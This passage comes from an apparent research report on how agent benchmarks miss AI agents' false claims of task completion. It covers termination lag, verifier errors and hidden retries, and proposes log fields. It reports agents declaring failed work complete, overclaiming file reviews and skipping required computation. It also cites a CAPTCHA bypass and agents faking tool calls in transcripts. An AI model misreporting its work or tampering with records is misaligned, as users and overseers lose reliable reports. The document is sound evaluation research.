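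The paper separates two ways of falling short. In "early termination", the agent calls "finish" before turn 100, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. In "non-finish", the agent never calls "finish", because it stops to wait for a user's reply or the system times out. The fourth column below is what remains after subtracting both.

| Model | Finished before turn 100 | Never finished | Finished later | Average turns | Average share of tests passed |
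|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 180.7 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 2.1% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 4.8% | 70.2 | 13.8% |

Short runs are somewhat suspect, because scores rose steadily as the imposed turn limit increased from 50 to 200. But the 100-turn cutoff isn't tied to whether the library is finished. A quarter of the tasks involve libraries of at most 1,500 lines, and an agent that built one correctly in 60 turns would still count as having terminated early.

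The cutoff also misses false claims that come later. Claude Sonnet 4 has an early-termination rate of zero, and the paper praises it as the most robust agent. It called "finish" on about 102 of the 104 tasks, yet only five of its libraries passed every test. If a "finish" call is a claim that the task is done, as the paper assumes, at least 97 of those claims were false by the strict standard of passing every test. Its libraries passed an average of 37% of tests, so the failing ones can't all have been close to passing.

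The non-finish rate has a different problem, because it combines agents that ran out of time with agents that asked a question. GPT-5 tended to stop and ask whether it should proceed, and the benchmark never replied. Asking this is not a false completion claim. IterativeAgent's harness would have told GPT-5 to take the next step, so its low score partly reflects the benchmark's design. A log could distinguish the two cases by recording "waiting for user" and "timed out" as separate termination reasons.

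### Agents that succeed and keep working

Agents also make the opposite error and continue after the task is done, like the robots in VIGIL that reached the goal and never reported it. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured this in coding agents that fix reported bugs. After every step, they saved the agent's patch (its changes to the code). After the run, they tested each distinct patch with the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement did not affect its behaviour.

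If the first correct patch appears at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the termination lag is $S - F$, and its share of the run is $(S - F)/S$. The table gives medians for runs that ended with a correct patch, on a set of Python tasks (Verified) and a set in nine programming languages (Multilingual). The last column is calculated from the solve rate and the share of correct patches lost.

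| Model and task set | Solved at the end | First correct patch | Steps after it | Share of run after it | Correct patch lost by the end | Correct at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | step 30 | 16 | 35% | 1% | about 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | step 34 | 18 | 37% | 8% | about 24% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | step 38 | 57 | 60% | 5% | about 59% |
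| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | step 50 | 56 | 54% | 8% | about 52% |

Newer commercial models behave similarly on Verified. Claude Haiku 5.5 spent a median of 54% of each solved run on steps after its first correct patch, and GPT-6 Luna spent 36%.

These extra steps add expense and time because each one requires another call to the model, and the text the model has to process keeps growing. Between the first correct patch and the end of the run, that text grew by a median of 28% to 78% across the four settings in the table.

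Continued work can also undo a correct result. Laguna-XS.2 later broke its patch in 39% of the Multilingual runs where it had reached a correct one. It repaired most of these, but 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one. Across all the settings for which Cim and colleagues report this share, it ranged from 1% to 8%. The benchmark records these runs as ordinary failures, although the agent had solved the task at one point. Cim and colleagues tested patches and did not examine closing messages, so their results can't show how many of these agents claimed success.

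A fixed budget could make agents spoil finished work more often, because they must keep acting after they finish. Scoring the best state instead of the last would restore the lost credit if the harness had saved that state. But no scoring rule can undo actions with real consequences. A customer-service agent with steps left might issue a second refund, and an agent acting as a patient advocate can't take back an appeal it has submitted or records it has sent to the wrong party.

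The lag isn't all waste, however. Agents spent 48% to 63% of these steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on inspecting files and changes. They can't see the hidden tests, so when they produce a correct patch, they may have no good evidence that it is correct. Stopping every run at the right step would require knowing the hidden test results in advance.

Stopping after the first edit would be a poor substitute. On Multilingual, Laguna-XS.2's first edit was correct in 48% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, or about 25% of all tasks. When it kept working, it solved 48% of all tasks. Making it submit its first edit would shorten runs but roughly halve its success rate, and the agent would have done less checking to support any claim that the bug was fixed.

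## Verification after the agent stops

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Kimi K3 on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the openJiuwen harness, it passed 18 tasks and failed 45. It ended 35 of the failed runs with a final report, and in each report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. Li and colleagues found these false completion claims only by reading the reports.

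If the benchmark had scored runs by the agent's own claims, the score would have been 84% instead of 29%, assuming the agent also claimed success in the 18 runs it passed. Verification corrected the score, but the corrected score would have been the same if the agent had admitted all 45 failures.

### Hidden tests that run once

Terminal-Bench runs on Harbor, a software library that gives each agent an isolated environment to work in. Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* explains that after the agent stops, a test script runs inside the environment and writes 1 for success or 0 for failure to a reward file. The agent can't change its work at that point, and it never learns the result.

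The agent's claim of completion is recorded only in the log of the run. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation, Terminal-Bench's reference agent saves such a log automatically, while the reward comes from a separate verifier result. Counting false completion claims requires comparing each run's log with its verifier result.

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Terminus 2 on 5,723 terminal tasks they had built to produce training data. After each run, they tested the state the agent had left behind and stored the result with the record of the run, keeping failures as well as successes. This is a useful model because a researcher could search the failures for runs in which the agent had set "task complete". A collection of only successful runs would omit every false claim that the verifier caught.

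### Asking the agent to confirm

A harness can also prompt the agent to confirm its completion claim before ending the run. Terminus 2 appears to do this. A guide to modifying the agent, hosted on SkillsMP, a site that collects instruction files for agents, lists a method that sets "what to ask on the 'are you sure?' step". Harbor's documentation page for the agent doesn't mention the step, so its readers might not realise that a run can contain two completion claims, one before the question and one after it.

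openJiuwen, as Li and colleagues set it up, asks the agent to re-check every stated requirement before it finishes. The request appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 runs. Since only nine runs went without it, at least 26 of the 35 false reports came from runs in which the harness had asked for another check. Li and colleagues also compared six pairs of Kimi runs on the same tasks, one in openJiuwen and one in a simpler harness called PI. The request led to extra testing but didn't decide the outcome in any pair.

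One failed run shows why asking an agent to re-check its work may not help. The agent had to design a small game console in a hardware description language, and its video output had to match a reference exactly. The reference image was hidden, so the agent built its own model of the console to compare against. It repaired several faults, and the mismatch fell more than a hundredfold. To remove the rest, it compared frame 40 of the hardware's output with frame 60 of its own model, got a mismatch of zero and took this as proof. When prompted by the harness to re-check, it spent seven more turns repeating the same comparison and again reported a perfect match. The verifier found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

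In three other failed runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something outside its own work, such as a defect in its test code. Each time, the verifier's tests later failed on the item the agent had dismissed.

The request can also leave a correct claim in place. In an image-editing task, Kimi declared the task complete, received the request, ran one more check and passed. That is the desired result, but one case can't show how often agents abandon correct work after such a request.

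### Would agents withdraw the right claims?

To find out, a researcher would have to know whether the work was correct when the agent first claimed to have finished. The harness could save the state at that moment, run the verifier on the saved copy without telling the agent, and then ask for confirmation. Each run would fall into one of four groups:

| Work at the first claim | Agent confirms | Agent withdraws the claim |
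|---|---|---|
| Correct | true claim stands | true claim lost, and further edits may spoil the work |
| Wrong | false claim stands | false claim withdrawn, and the agent may repair the work |

Li and colleagues' results don't provide these four counts. The closest measurements concern how agents check their own work, not how they answer a confirmation prompt. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, all using Terminus 2. Language models read each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, which let them compare the agent's own check with the true state of the work.

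| What Luo and colleagues measured | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Check found an error when the solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| Check found no error when the solution was correct | 90.3% |
| Solution was wrong when the check found an error | 92.7% |
| Solution was correct when the check found no error | 51.5% |
| Agent repaired the error it had found | 49.4% |

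At these average rates, agents would overlook the errors in about 39 of 100 wrong solutions, find and repair those in about 30, and find but fail to repair those in about 31. Agents could admit failure in the last group, but they would have no reason to doubt the solutions whose errors they overlooked.

If agents withdrew claims only when a check found an error, most withdrawals would be justified, but many false claims would remain. A confirmation prompt could produce worse results than this, because an agent that claims completion has usually checked its work already, and the remaining errors are largely ones its checks miss. The figures may include some effect of confirmation, since Terminus 2 has its own "are you sure?" step. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the harness may have influenced how often agents checked.

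Continuing to work after the first complete solution helped overall. The ten agents' success rates rose by an average of 25.4 points between that solution and the end of the run. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing its work. The trained models turned a correct solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs. This suggests that agents can check more without spoiling much finished work, though these models were specifically trained to check.

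Agents may respond better to evidence, such as a failed test, than to a question like "are you sure?", which contains no evidence about the task. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) counted 33 unsupported final claims in 512 first responses from a Qwen model. "Unsupported" means that the model lacked evidence for the claim, not necessarily that the claim was false. The model corrected all 33 when it received evidence that ruled them out. The paper warns that these were selected cases in an artificial setup and don't show a general ability to self-correct.

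### Retries and the first claim

Some harnesses give the agent that evidence by returning the verifier's result. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has this option. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* page, the standard agent works until it calls a tool named "submit", and by default it gets one attempt. If a developer allows more, the task's own scorer grades each submission, and the agent may continue after an incorrect one. UK AISI compares this to an engineer who attempts a fix several times with tests providing feedback.

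That fairly measures what an agent can achieve with feedback, but it can hide a false completion claim, as a fixed budget can. If the verifier rejects the booking agent's first "done" and the agent then issues the refund, the run scores 1 and its last claim is true, even though its first was false.

A larger invented example shows how many false completion claims can be hidden. An agent makes up to three attempts at each of 100 tasks and says "done" every time it submits.

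| Attempt | Submissions | Correct | False completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Third | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The published success rate is 90%. If the log includes only the last submission from each run, it contains 10 false completion claims, but the agent made 65 across 40 runs. With a single attempt, the same agent would have scored 60% and made 40 false claims. Retries raised the success rate without making the agent's first completion claim more reliable.

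Counting every false completion claim requires a record of each claim and its verdict. Inspect can keep part of this record. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* reference describes a score event with a field showing whether the score was intermediate, so the log can keep the verdict on a rejected attempt. But according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* reference, Inspect by default removes calls to "submit" from the message history and leaves what looks like an ordinary message. Someone who reads only the messages may not be able to tell which were submissions.

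Retries also change what a submission means. An agent that knows it has three attempts can use the first to test a guess. In Inspect's example, the task is to find a hidden text string, and the agent risks little by trying a likely one. Such a submission isn't a completion claim unless the agent also says the answer is right. An admission of failure after a rejection is also weak evidence, because the agent already knows that its answer failed.

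#### Prompts that discourage admissions

Harnesses often send the agent a message when it stops without formally submitting. In Inspect, the default message is an instruction to proceed to the next step using its best judgement and to call "submit" if it believes it has completed the task. The message doesn't cover the case where the agent can't do the task. A booking agent that had just written that it couldn't issue the refund would receive the same text, and if it then submitted, it might be trying to get out of the loop rather than claiming success. Developers can replace the message or end the run when the agent stops without submitting.

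Li and colleagues describe a case where such a prompt changed the outcome. GPT-6 Astra was working on a web task when it met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent a general instruction to continue, and the agent then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and finished the task, scoring 1. That score does not show that the agent had first handed the problem back to the user. Li and colleagues point out that a company deploying the agent may prefer the behaviour in the lower-scoring runs.

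### Tests the agent can run itself

A benchmark can also give the agent the tests that will decide its score in advance. The agent can run them, so it doesn't have to judge unaided whether it has finished. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) excludes Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to build software libraries, for this reason.

Open tests should make false completion claims rarer, but they also change what the rate of false claims measures. With hidden tests, an agent may make a false claim only because it failed to notice what was missing. That explanation is much less plausible if the agent has run the scoring tests, seen a failure and still reported success. Open tests measure whether the agent reports a result it has seen, but they give little evidence of whether it can recognise unfinished work without them, which a user without a test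 suite needs to know.

ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks the study did use, lies between the two. It hides its tests but gives the agent a working copy of the program it has to rebuild. The agent can run this copy on any input and compare the output with its own version's, but it still has to choose the inputs and decide when it has tested enough.

On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when its own checks passed, but it had passed 47% of the hidden tests. The pass rate rose to 75% when Lyu, Yin and Zhang added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to try every part of the original program before writing any code and to check each recorded behaviour before finishing. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without the extra sentence.

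Runs in these setups normally end when the agent declares the task complete. Better checking improved the programs by 41 points between the worst result and the best, but all three declarations were still false if "complete" means passing every hidden test. A benchmark that awards partial credit therefore needs a threshold for how much of the task must work before a claim of completion counts as true.

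### When the verifier rejects correct work

So far, this report has treated the verifier's verdict as correct, but verifiers make mistakes. Suppose an agent claims success in each of 200 runs, and 140 of those claims are true. The verifier rejects all 60 false claims but also wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 126 | 14 | 140 |
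| Task not done | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The benchmark shows 74 false completion claims when there are 60, and a success rate of 63% when the true rate is 70%. Almost a fifth of the claims it counts as false are true.

The problem gets worse as agents improve. If the agent had completed 190 of the 200 tasks, the same verifier would reject 19 correct results and ten unfinished ones. It would count 29 claims as false, nearly three times the real number, though about two thirds of them would be true.

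If the error rates are known, the count can be corrected. Let $N$ be the number of runs, all with a completion claim, and $F$ the number of claims that are really false. Let $r$ be the share of correct work that the verifier rejects and $e$ the share of unfinished work that it passes. The number of false claims the benchmark shows is

$$F_{\text{shown}} = r(N - F) + (1 - e)F$$

and solving for $F$ gives

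$$F = \frac{F_{\text{shown}} - rN}{1 - r - e}$$

provided that $r + e$ is less than 1. In the example, this is $(74 - 20)/0.9 = 60$. The correction repairs the total but can't identify which 14 of the 74 rejected claims were true. Somebody would have to examine the work.

Broken verifiers are common among the tasks that agents fail most. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. An automated check reduced these to 307. Human reviewers then examined the remaining tasks and rejected roughly one third of the hardest candidates as broken.

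A faulty verifier can make a true completion claim look false. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes, the tests check for specific internal labels and log message formats that are missing from the instructions. An agent could make the requested change correctly, report that it was done, and fail. Similarly, the verifier for CRustBench, in which agents translate C programs into Rust, requires one handwritten interface and rejects a correct translation whose function signatures differ.

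Other faults can lower the score without adding false completion claims. In all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks that reached human review, the verifier waited for simulated events that never occurred, so every run timed out. If those agents never declared that they had finished, their runs would count as failures but not as false completion claims.

The one-third figure is the share of defective tasks, not wrongly rejected runs, and Shi and colleagues looked only at tasks that models rarely passed. A task whose tests reject correct work is especially likely to be in that group. The figure is therefore neither an error rate for benchmarks as a whole nor the $r$ in the formula, and multiplying it by the number of completion claims in an ordinary benchmark would greatly exaggerate the problem.

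A missing verdict can also look like a rejection. Harbor's sample code for reading a reward returns 0 when there is none. Li and colleagues rerun tasks affected by infrastructure faults, then give zero to any task without a valid result. This rule is workable for a success rate, but it can overcount false completion claims because nobody has shown that the claim was wrong.

### When weak tests pass bad work

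Verifiers can err in the other direction by accepting unfinished work, which inflates the score and records a false completion claim as true. If the verifier in the 200-run example passed 10% of the unfinished tasks and made no other mistakes, it would detect 54 of the 60 false claims and count the other six as successes.

A weak test for the flight booking might check only that the customer is on the Thursday flight. Both the agent that falsely announced the refund and the agent that admitted it couldn't issue the refund would pass. The benchmark would then record the second agent's honest report of failure as a mistake.

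Common quality checks may not catch such a test. Harbor tasks can include a reference solution, which should pass all the tests. Cheng and colleagues also require every test to fail in the untouched environment, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing. The weak booking test meets both requirements, because it passes after a correct solution changes the flight and refunds the money, and fails while the customer is still booked for Friday. Neither check covers half-finished work, where many false completion claims arise. A better check would run the tests on deliberately incomplete solutions, such as a changed flight with no refund.

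The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the total. If the verifier wrongly rejected 14 of the 140 correct results and wrongly passed 14 of the 60 unfinished ones, it would count 60 false completion claims, the correct total. But 14 of those claims would be true, and it would have missed 14 false ones.

Each retry gives a weak verifier another chance to accept unfinished work. If each new version of an unfinished task had an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent with three attempts would pass 27% of the time. Tests usually give the same verdict on identical work, so resubmitting it unchanged usually gains nothing. But an agent that learns of each rejection can keep changing its work until it passes the tests, even if the task is still unfinished. If a language model grades the work, confident wording may also help bad work pass.

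Audits that begin with failures are poorly suited to finding these errors. Weak tests pass too many runs, so a filter for low success rates tends to remove the tasks that have them. Shi and colleagues looked for both wrongful passes and wrongful failures in their final 100 tasks, but all 100 had already survived such a filter. To find the false completion claims that weak tests hide, auditors need to examine a sample of the runs that passed.

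## What to log so that false completion claims become visible

To count false completion claims, a benchmark has to store why each run ended, what the agent claimed, and the verifier's result. The first and last take almost no work to record, because the harness ends the run and the verifier already returns a result. Recording the claim may require changing the benchmark, because many agents can express it only in prose.

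### The minimum record

The termination reason shows whether the agent or something else ended the run. It needs at least these values: the agent's stop action, an unanswered question to the user, a limit on steps, tokens or time, a technical error, and success detected by the environment.

Shi and colleagues ran nine models, each in two harnesses, on Harbor-Index, the 82 difficult tasks that passed their audit. Of the 1,476 runs, 453 timed out without an answer. The timeout rate was 42% in Terminus 2 and 26% in alternatives such as Codex and Claude Code. Changing the harness may let more runs get far enough to contain a completion claim, so false claims could rise even if the model checks its work just as carefully.

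When a log doesn't clearly record why a run ended, researchers have to reconstruct the reason. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had to separate technical failures from the agents' own when they audited saved runs in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They combined the termination record with the text of the run and usage counters, and looked for signs such as exhausted credit or a run with no tool calls.

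The status is the agent's own account of the outcome, which it picks from a short list:

| Status | Meaning | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| complete | the agent did everything the task asked | flight changed, refund issued |
| partial | it did some of the task | flight changed, refund not issued |
| not done | it achieved nothing the task asked for | reservation not found |
| infeasible | nobody could do the task with these tools and rules | the fare allows no changes |
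| none | the agent gave no status | the harness ended the run at step 30 |

The status needs a "partial" value because agents often leave work half done. About a third of the closing summaries in BABA-Bench described both finished and unfinished work. "Infeasible" needs its own value because it is a claim about the task, which a benchmark can also check. An agent that calls a feasible booking impossible has made a mistake, but the customer still learns that she has no refund. The log should also keep the status separate from the task's answer, whereas VIGIL uses one field for both.

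Only the agent should choose a status. If it gives none, the harness should enter only "none". In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the text of Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs in its hand-crafted part, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent that directed the others, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

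Treating those answers as completion claims would blame agents for 25 statements they never made. Who&When also names the agent responsible for each failure, but in 21 of the 25 runs that isn't the agent whose request caused the crash. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such runs separately from agents' errors. Under the rule above, each run would have the termination reason "technical error" and the status "none".

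The verifier result needs three possible values, pass, fail and "no valid result", so that a broken test environment doesn't make true claims look false. It must also come from checking the work as the agent left it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to an older version of the code, and the new version had not started. A benchmark can avoid this confusion by saving the final state under an identifier and storing that identifier with the result.

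With these fields, a benchmark can publish the exact share of false completion claims instead of the limits derived earlier. It should exclude runs without a valid verifier result from the total.

### Fields that help explain a false claim

The minimum record is enough to count false completion claims. Researchers who want to know how they arose, or whether the count is right, need more:

| Optional field | What researchers can recover from it |
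|---|---|
| Author of the ending | whether the agent or the harness wrote the final answer or submitted the work |
| Final message | claims that the status leaves out or contradicts |
| Every earlier claim, with its verdict | false claims that a successful retry would otherwise hide |
| Budget left | whether the agent could have continued |
| Scores of intermediate states | whether the agent came close, or finished and then spoiled its work |
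| Tool record | what the agent did, and what evidence it had when it made the claim |

The author field lets others check that the harness followed the rule about statuses. It also covers cases where a harness automatically submits an unfinished patch on the agent's behalf.

The final message matters because the user reads it and doesn't read the status. An agent could choose the status "partial" and still tell the customer that everything is settled. Benchmarks should report the number of such conflicts separately, because either the status or the message could be wrong. Judging whether a message claims success is often easy. In a study by Sediqin and colleagues, annotators agreed on 48 of 50 closing messages from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Text patterns also matched the annotators' judgements well, with an F1 score of 0.91 (a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

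A tool record is useful only if it is complete and the agent can't alter it. Some agents pass work to subagents, which are further copies of a model with their own logs. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 61 of 100 runs, so the researchers had to add the subagents' records to the main one. Otherwise, files that a subagent had opened would have looked unread, and a true claim of a complete review would have looked false.

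Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls. The harness should therefore write the tool record itself, in a place the agent can't reach.

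A reliable tool record lets researchers check whether an agent already had evidence against its claim. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full. In 68 of them, something earlier in the run contradicted the error that led to the failure, and in 60 of those, no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The counts are provisional because no human has checked the model's labels against a second reading, but each label points to a specific step that readers can look up.

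### A sample record

Suppose release 2 of the airline's support agent falsely announces the $110 refund. A full record of the run could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | release 2, booking task 37, attempt 1 |
| **Termination reason** | agent's stop action |
| **Status** | complete |
| **Verifier result** | fail: Thursday flight correct, refund missing |
| State checked | saved copy 37-1-final |
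| Author of the ending | agent |
| Final message | "You are on the Thursday flight, and $110 is on its way to your card." |
| Earlier claims | none |
| Budget left | 18 of 30 steps |
| Intermediate scores | fail after step 9, when the flight changed |
| Tool record | step 9: flight change succeeded; step 11: refund returned an error; step 12: stop |

The three entries in bold identify a false completion claim, and the others narrow down the explanation for it. The agent had 18 steps left, so it wasn't forced to stop, and the refund tool had returned an error just before the agent announced the refund. If the agent had admitted that the refund was missing, only the status and the final message would differ.

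### The results table for the two releases

The airline's supplier published success rates of 60% and 65% for its two releases. With the minimum record, it could have published the table below. The whole example is invented, including the split of release 1's 30 admissions. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works for small samples and for shares near 0 or 100%.

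| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid verifier result | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that the agent ended | 100 | 100 |
| Passed, status "complete" | 60 | 65 |
| Failed, status "complete" (false completion claims) | 10 | 35 |
| Failed, status "partial" | 24 | 0 |
| Failed, status "not done" | 4 | 0 |
| Failed, status "infeasible" | 2 | 0 |
| Failed, no status | 0 | 0 |
| Verified success rate | 60% (50–69%) | 65% (55–74%) |
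| How often "complete" was true | 86% (76–92%) | 65% (55–74%) |
| Share of failures claimed as successes | 25% (14–40%) | 100% (90–100%) |

The intervals for the two releases' success rates overlap so much that the five-point gain could be chance. The intervals for the share of failures claimed as successes are far apart, so the rise in that share almost certainly isn't chance. The supplier published the gain but left out the rise in failures claimed as successes.

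The counts also let readers calculate rates the supplier didn't choose. An airline that wants to know how many cases its staff would have to take over can add up the 30 admissions. If it considers "infeasible" a correct answer for some bookings, it can examine those two runs separately.

A supplier should also state the test conditions, because they can sharply change the rate of false claims. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports false claims of success alongside outcomes for 16 models, on ordinary tasks and on versions of the same tasks with hazards such as faults or injected instructions. On average, agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs without hazards, 39.8% with a fault, and 61.4% when several kinds of hazard occurred together. They abandoned the task in at most 0.5% of runs under any condition. The six models with the lowest rates of false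 success on ordinary tasks had the six largest increases under hazards, so a buyer who chose a model for its low rate on ordinary tasks could badly underestimate its rate under hazards.

### What public logs already contain

Several benchmarks already publish most of the minimum record, but spread across files or written in prose:

| Public record | Fields it contains | What a reader still has to work out |
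|---|---|---|
| AppWorld experiment records | status "success" or "fail", score | what the agent claimed, if anything, in runs without a status |
| τ²-Bench leaderboard data | full conversation, score | the status, from the closing message |
| Terminal-Bench runs in Harbor | "task complete" field, tool record, verifier result | whether the agent admitted a failure |
| Harbor-Index release | full runs, scores, audit files | the status, where an agent gives it only in words |
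| Who&When | full runs, the agent held responsible | whether an agent or the harness wrote the answer |
| ALFRED's modified evaluation script | scores, goal conditions met | the claim and the termination reason, neither of which it saves |

Terminal-Bench comes closest to a usable record of this kind. Sediqin and colleagues downloaded leaderboard runs for all 66 tasks in version 4.0 and could repeat the verification for 64 of them without asking the developers for anything or running the agents again. The other two tasks needed a graphics processor. The main thing the record lacks is a status for failure.

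AppWorld offers such a status, but many of its runs end without one. A benchmark can fix this by rejecting a stop action that lacks a status and recording "none" for runs that reach a limit.

### What audits find in different records

Without a typed status, a person or a model has to read each failed run and judge whether the agent falsely claimed success. Shi and colleagues labelled failures by three leading models on hard tasks, using labels that included false success claims. Two people labelled 200 runs and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.66. A language model then labelled 6,028 runs from 45 benchmarks, and its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.51. Agreement on six labels was so low that the researchers merged them into "Others". With a typed status, a program could find every failed run marked "complete", which would reduce the need for interpretation.

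An audit of failed runs can estimate how often agents report a failure as a success. Estimating how often a claim of "complete" is true also requires the passed runs.

#### Claims in runs that passed

For each saved run, Sediqin and colleagues used text patterns to decide whether the final message claimed success, then ran the task's own grader again on the saved work. They compared the claim with this new verdict, not the published score. If the agent claimed success and the work failed again, they counted a confirmed false claim. They call this a "lie", but add that they have shown only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it was.

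The Terminal-Bench results cover the 64 tasks that could be graded again. The last column shows the percentage of runs failing the repeated check in which the agent claimed success. The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from the published counts.

| Agent | Published passes | Confirmed false claims | Share of failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 5 | 25% |
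| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41 | 14 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 16 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 32 | 63% |

Claude Fable 5.1 passed more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol but falsely claimed success in a larger share of its failures. The samples are small, at 24 and 35 failures, and the runs came from leaderboard entries with different harnesses, so this difference may not come from the models. Newer versions did better in both families, but only the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly more than chance.

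Some of the confirmed false claims occurred in runs published as passes. In 12 of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench, the agent claimed success despite a concrete defect, such as a missing output. The same happened in 7 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. In each case, the saved work failed when the researchers repeated the grading. Anyone who compared the agent's status with the published score would have counted these claims as true.

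Random variation in the grader probably doesn't explain these results. On Agents' Last Exam, each task got the same verdict in all five repeats of the grading, and the researchers checked all the confirmed claims on Terminal-Bench by hand. Their method requires a saved copy of the work and a grader that others can run. For 11 of the 108 tasks on Agents' Last Exam, they couldn't run the grader offline, so they could neither confirm nor reject the claims.

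A passing result may also hide the fact that the agent skipped required work. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to annotate genetic variants and scored full marks. Repeated grading confirmed the pass and the agent's claim of success. The task required the agent to compute the answer, but the answer was already in the prompt. The researchers found this by tracing the value through the tool record. They judged that Claude Opus 5 got its answer without doing the required work in 1 of 22 passes on Agents' Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 10 of 21. If the computation is part of the task, the claim of completion is false in these runs, and checking only the final answer would not reveal this.

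#### Claims that the tool record contradicts

In OverclaimBench, the set of file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, an agent overclaims if its final report describes an action or a level of completion that its own tool record contradicts, whether or not the review reached the right conclusions. The booking agent would overclaim if it wrote "I checked that the refund went through" without checking, even if the refund had gone through.

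The problems planted in the files show this independence. Agents that opened every file still missed 32.4% of the problems. They reviewed the files poorly but did not overclaim which ones they had opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, so they still found more than two fifths of the problems. A benchmark that scored only the problems found would give these agents credit and would not detect their false claims.

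About 55% of all 1,140 runs, not just the incomplete ones, ended in a report that either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This count still misses a lot of unread material. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues deliberately didn't count partial reading as a gap, since an agent may have good reason to search a file instead of reading it all.

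Getting agents to work more thoroughly didn't make them report the remaining gaps reliably. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. When subagents were required, agents more often opened every file, but they still explicitly claimed completion in 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete. The researchers designed the five scenarios to make thorough review difficult, so the rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

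#### Claims that a status can't express

Reports on real work contain many statements besides "done". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 (37.24%), annotators found at least one "unfaithful" claim, which the conversation and tool records contradicted or did not support. This category is broader than false completion claims, because an unsupported statement may be true.

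The study also sorted 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after developers challenged them. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. A typed status could expose some of them, but the other 104 were different kinds of error. One agent added four files and reported that pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. Another cut a code checker's output down to a line that confirmed only that the check had run, then reported "All clean". Both agents had done real work, and a correct status would not have exposed either error.

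The study's detector, which used GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on these patterns, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This is encouraging for developers who have full tool records but no hidden tests. However, the researchers developed the detector and labelled the test reports themselves, and all the reports came from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their sessions.

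### What system cards report

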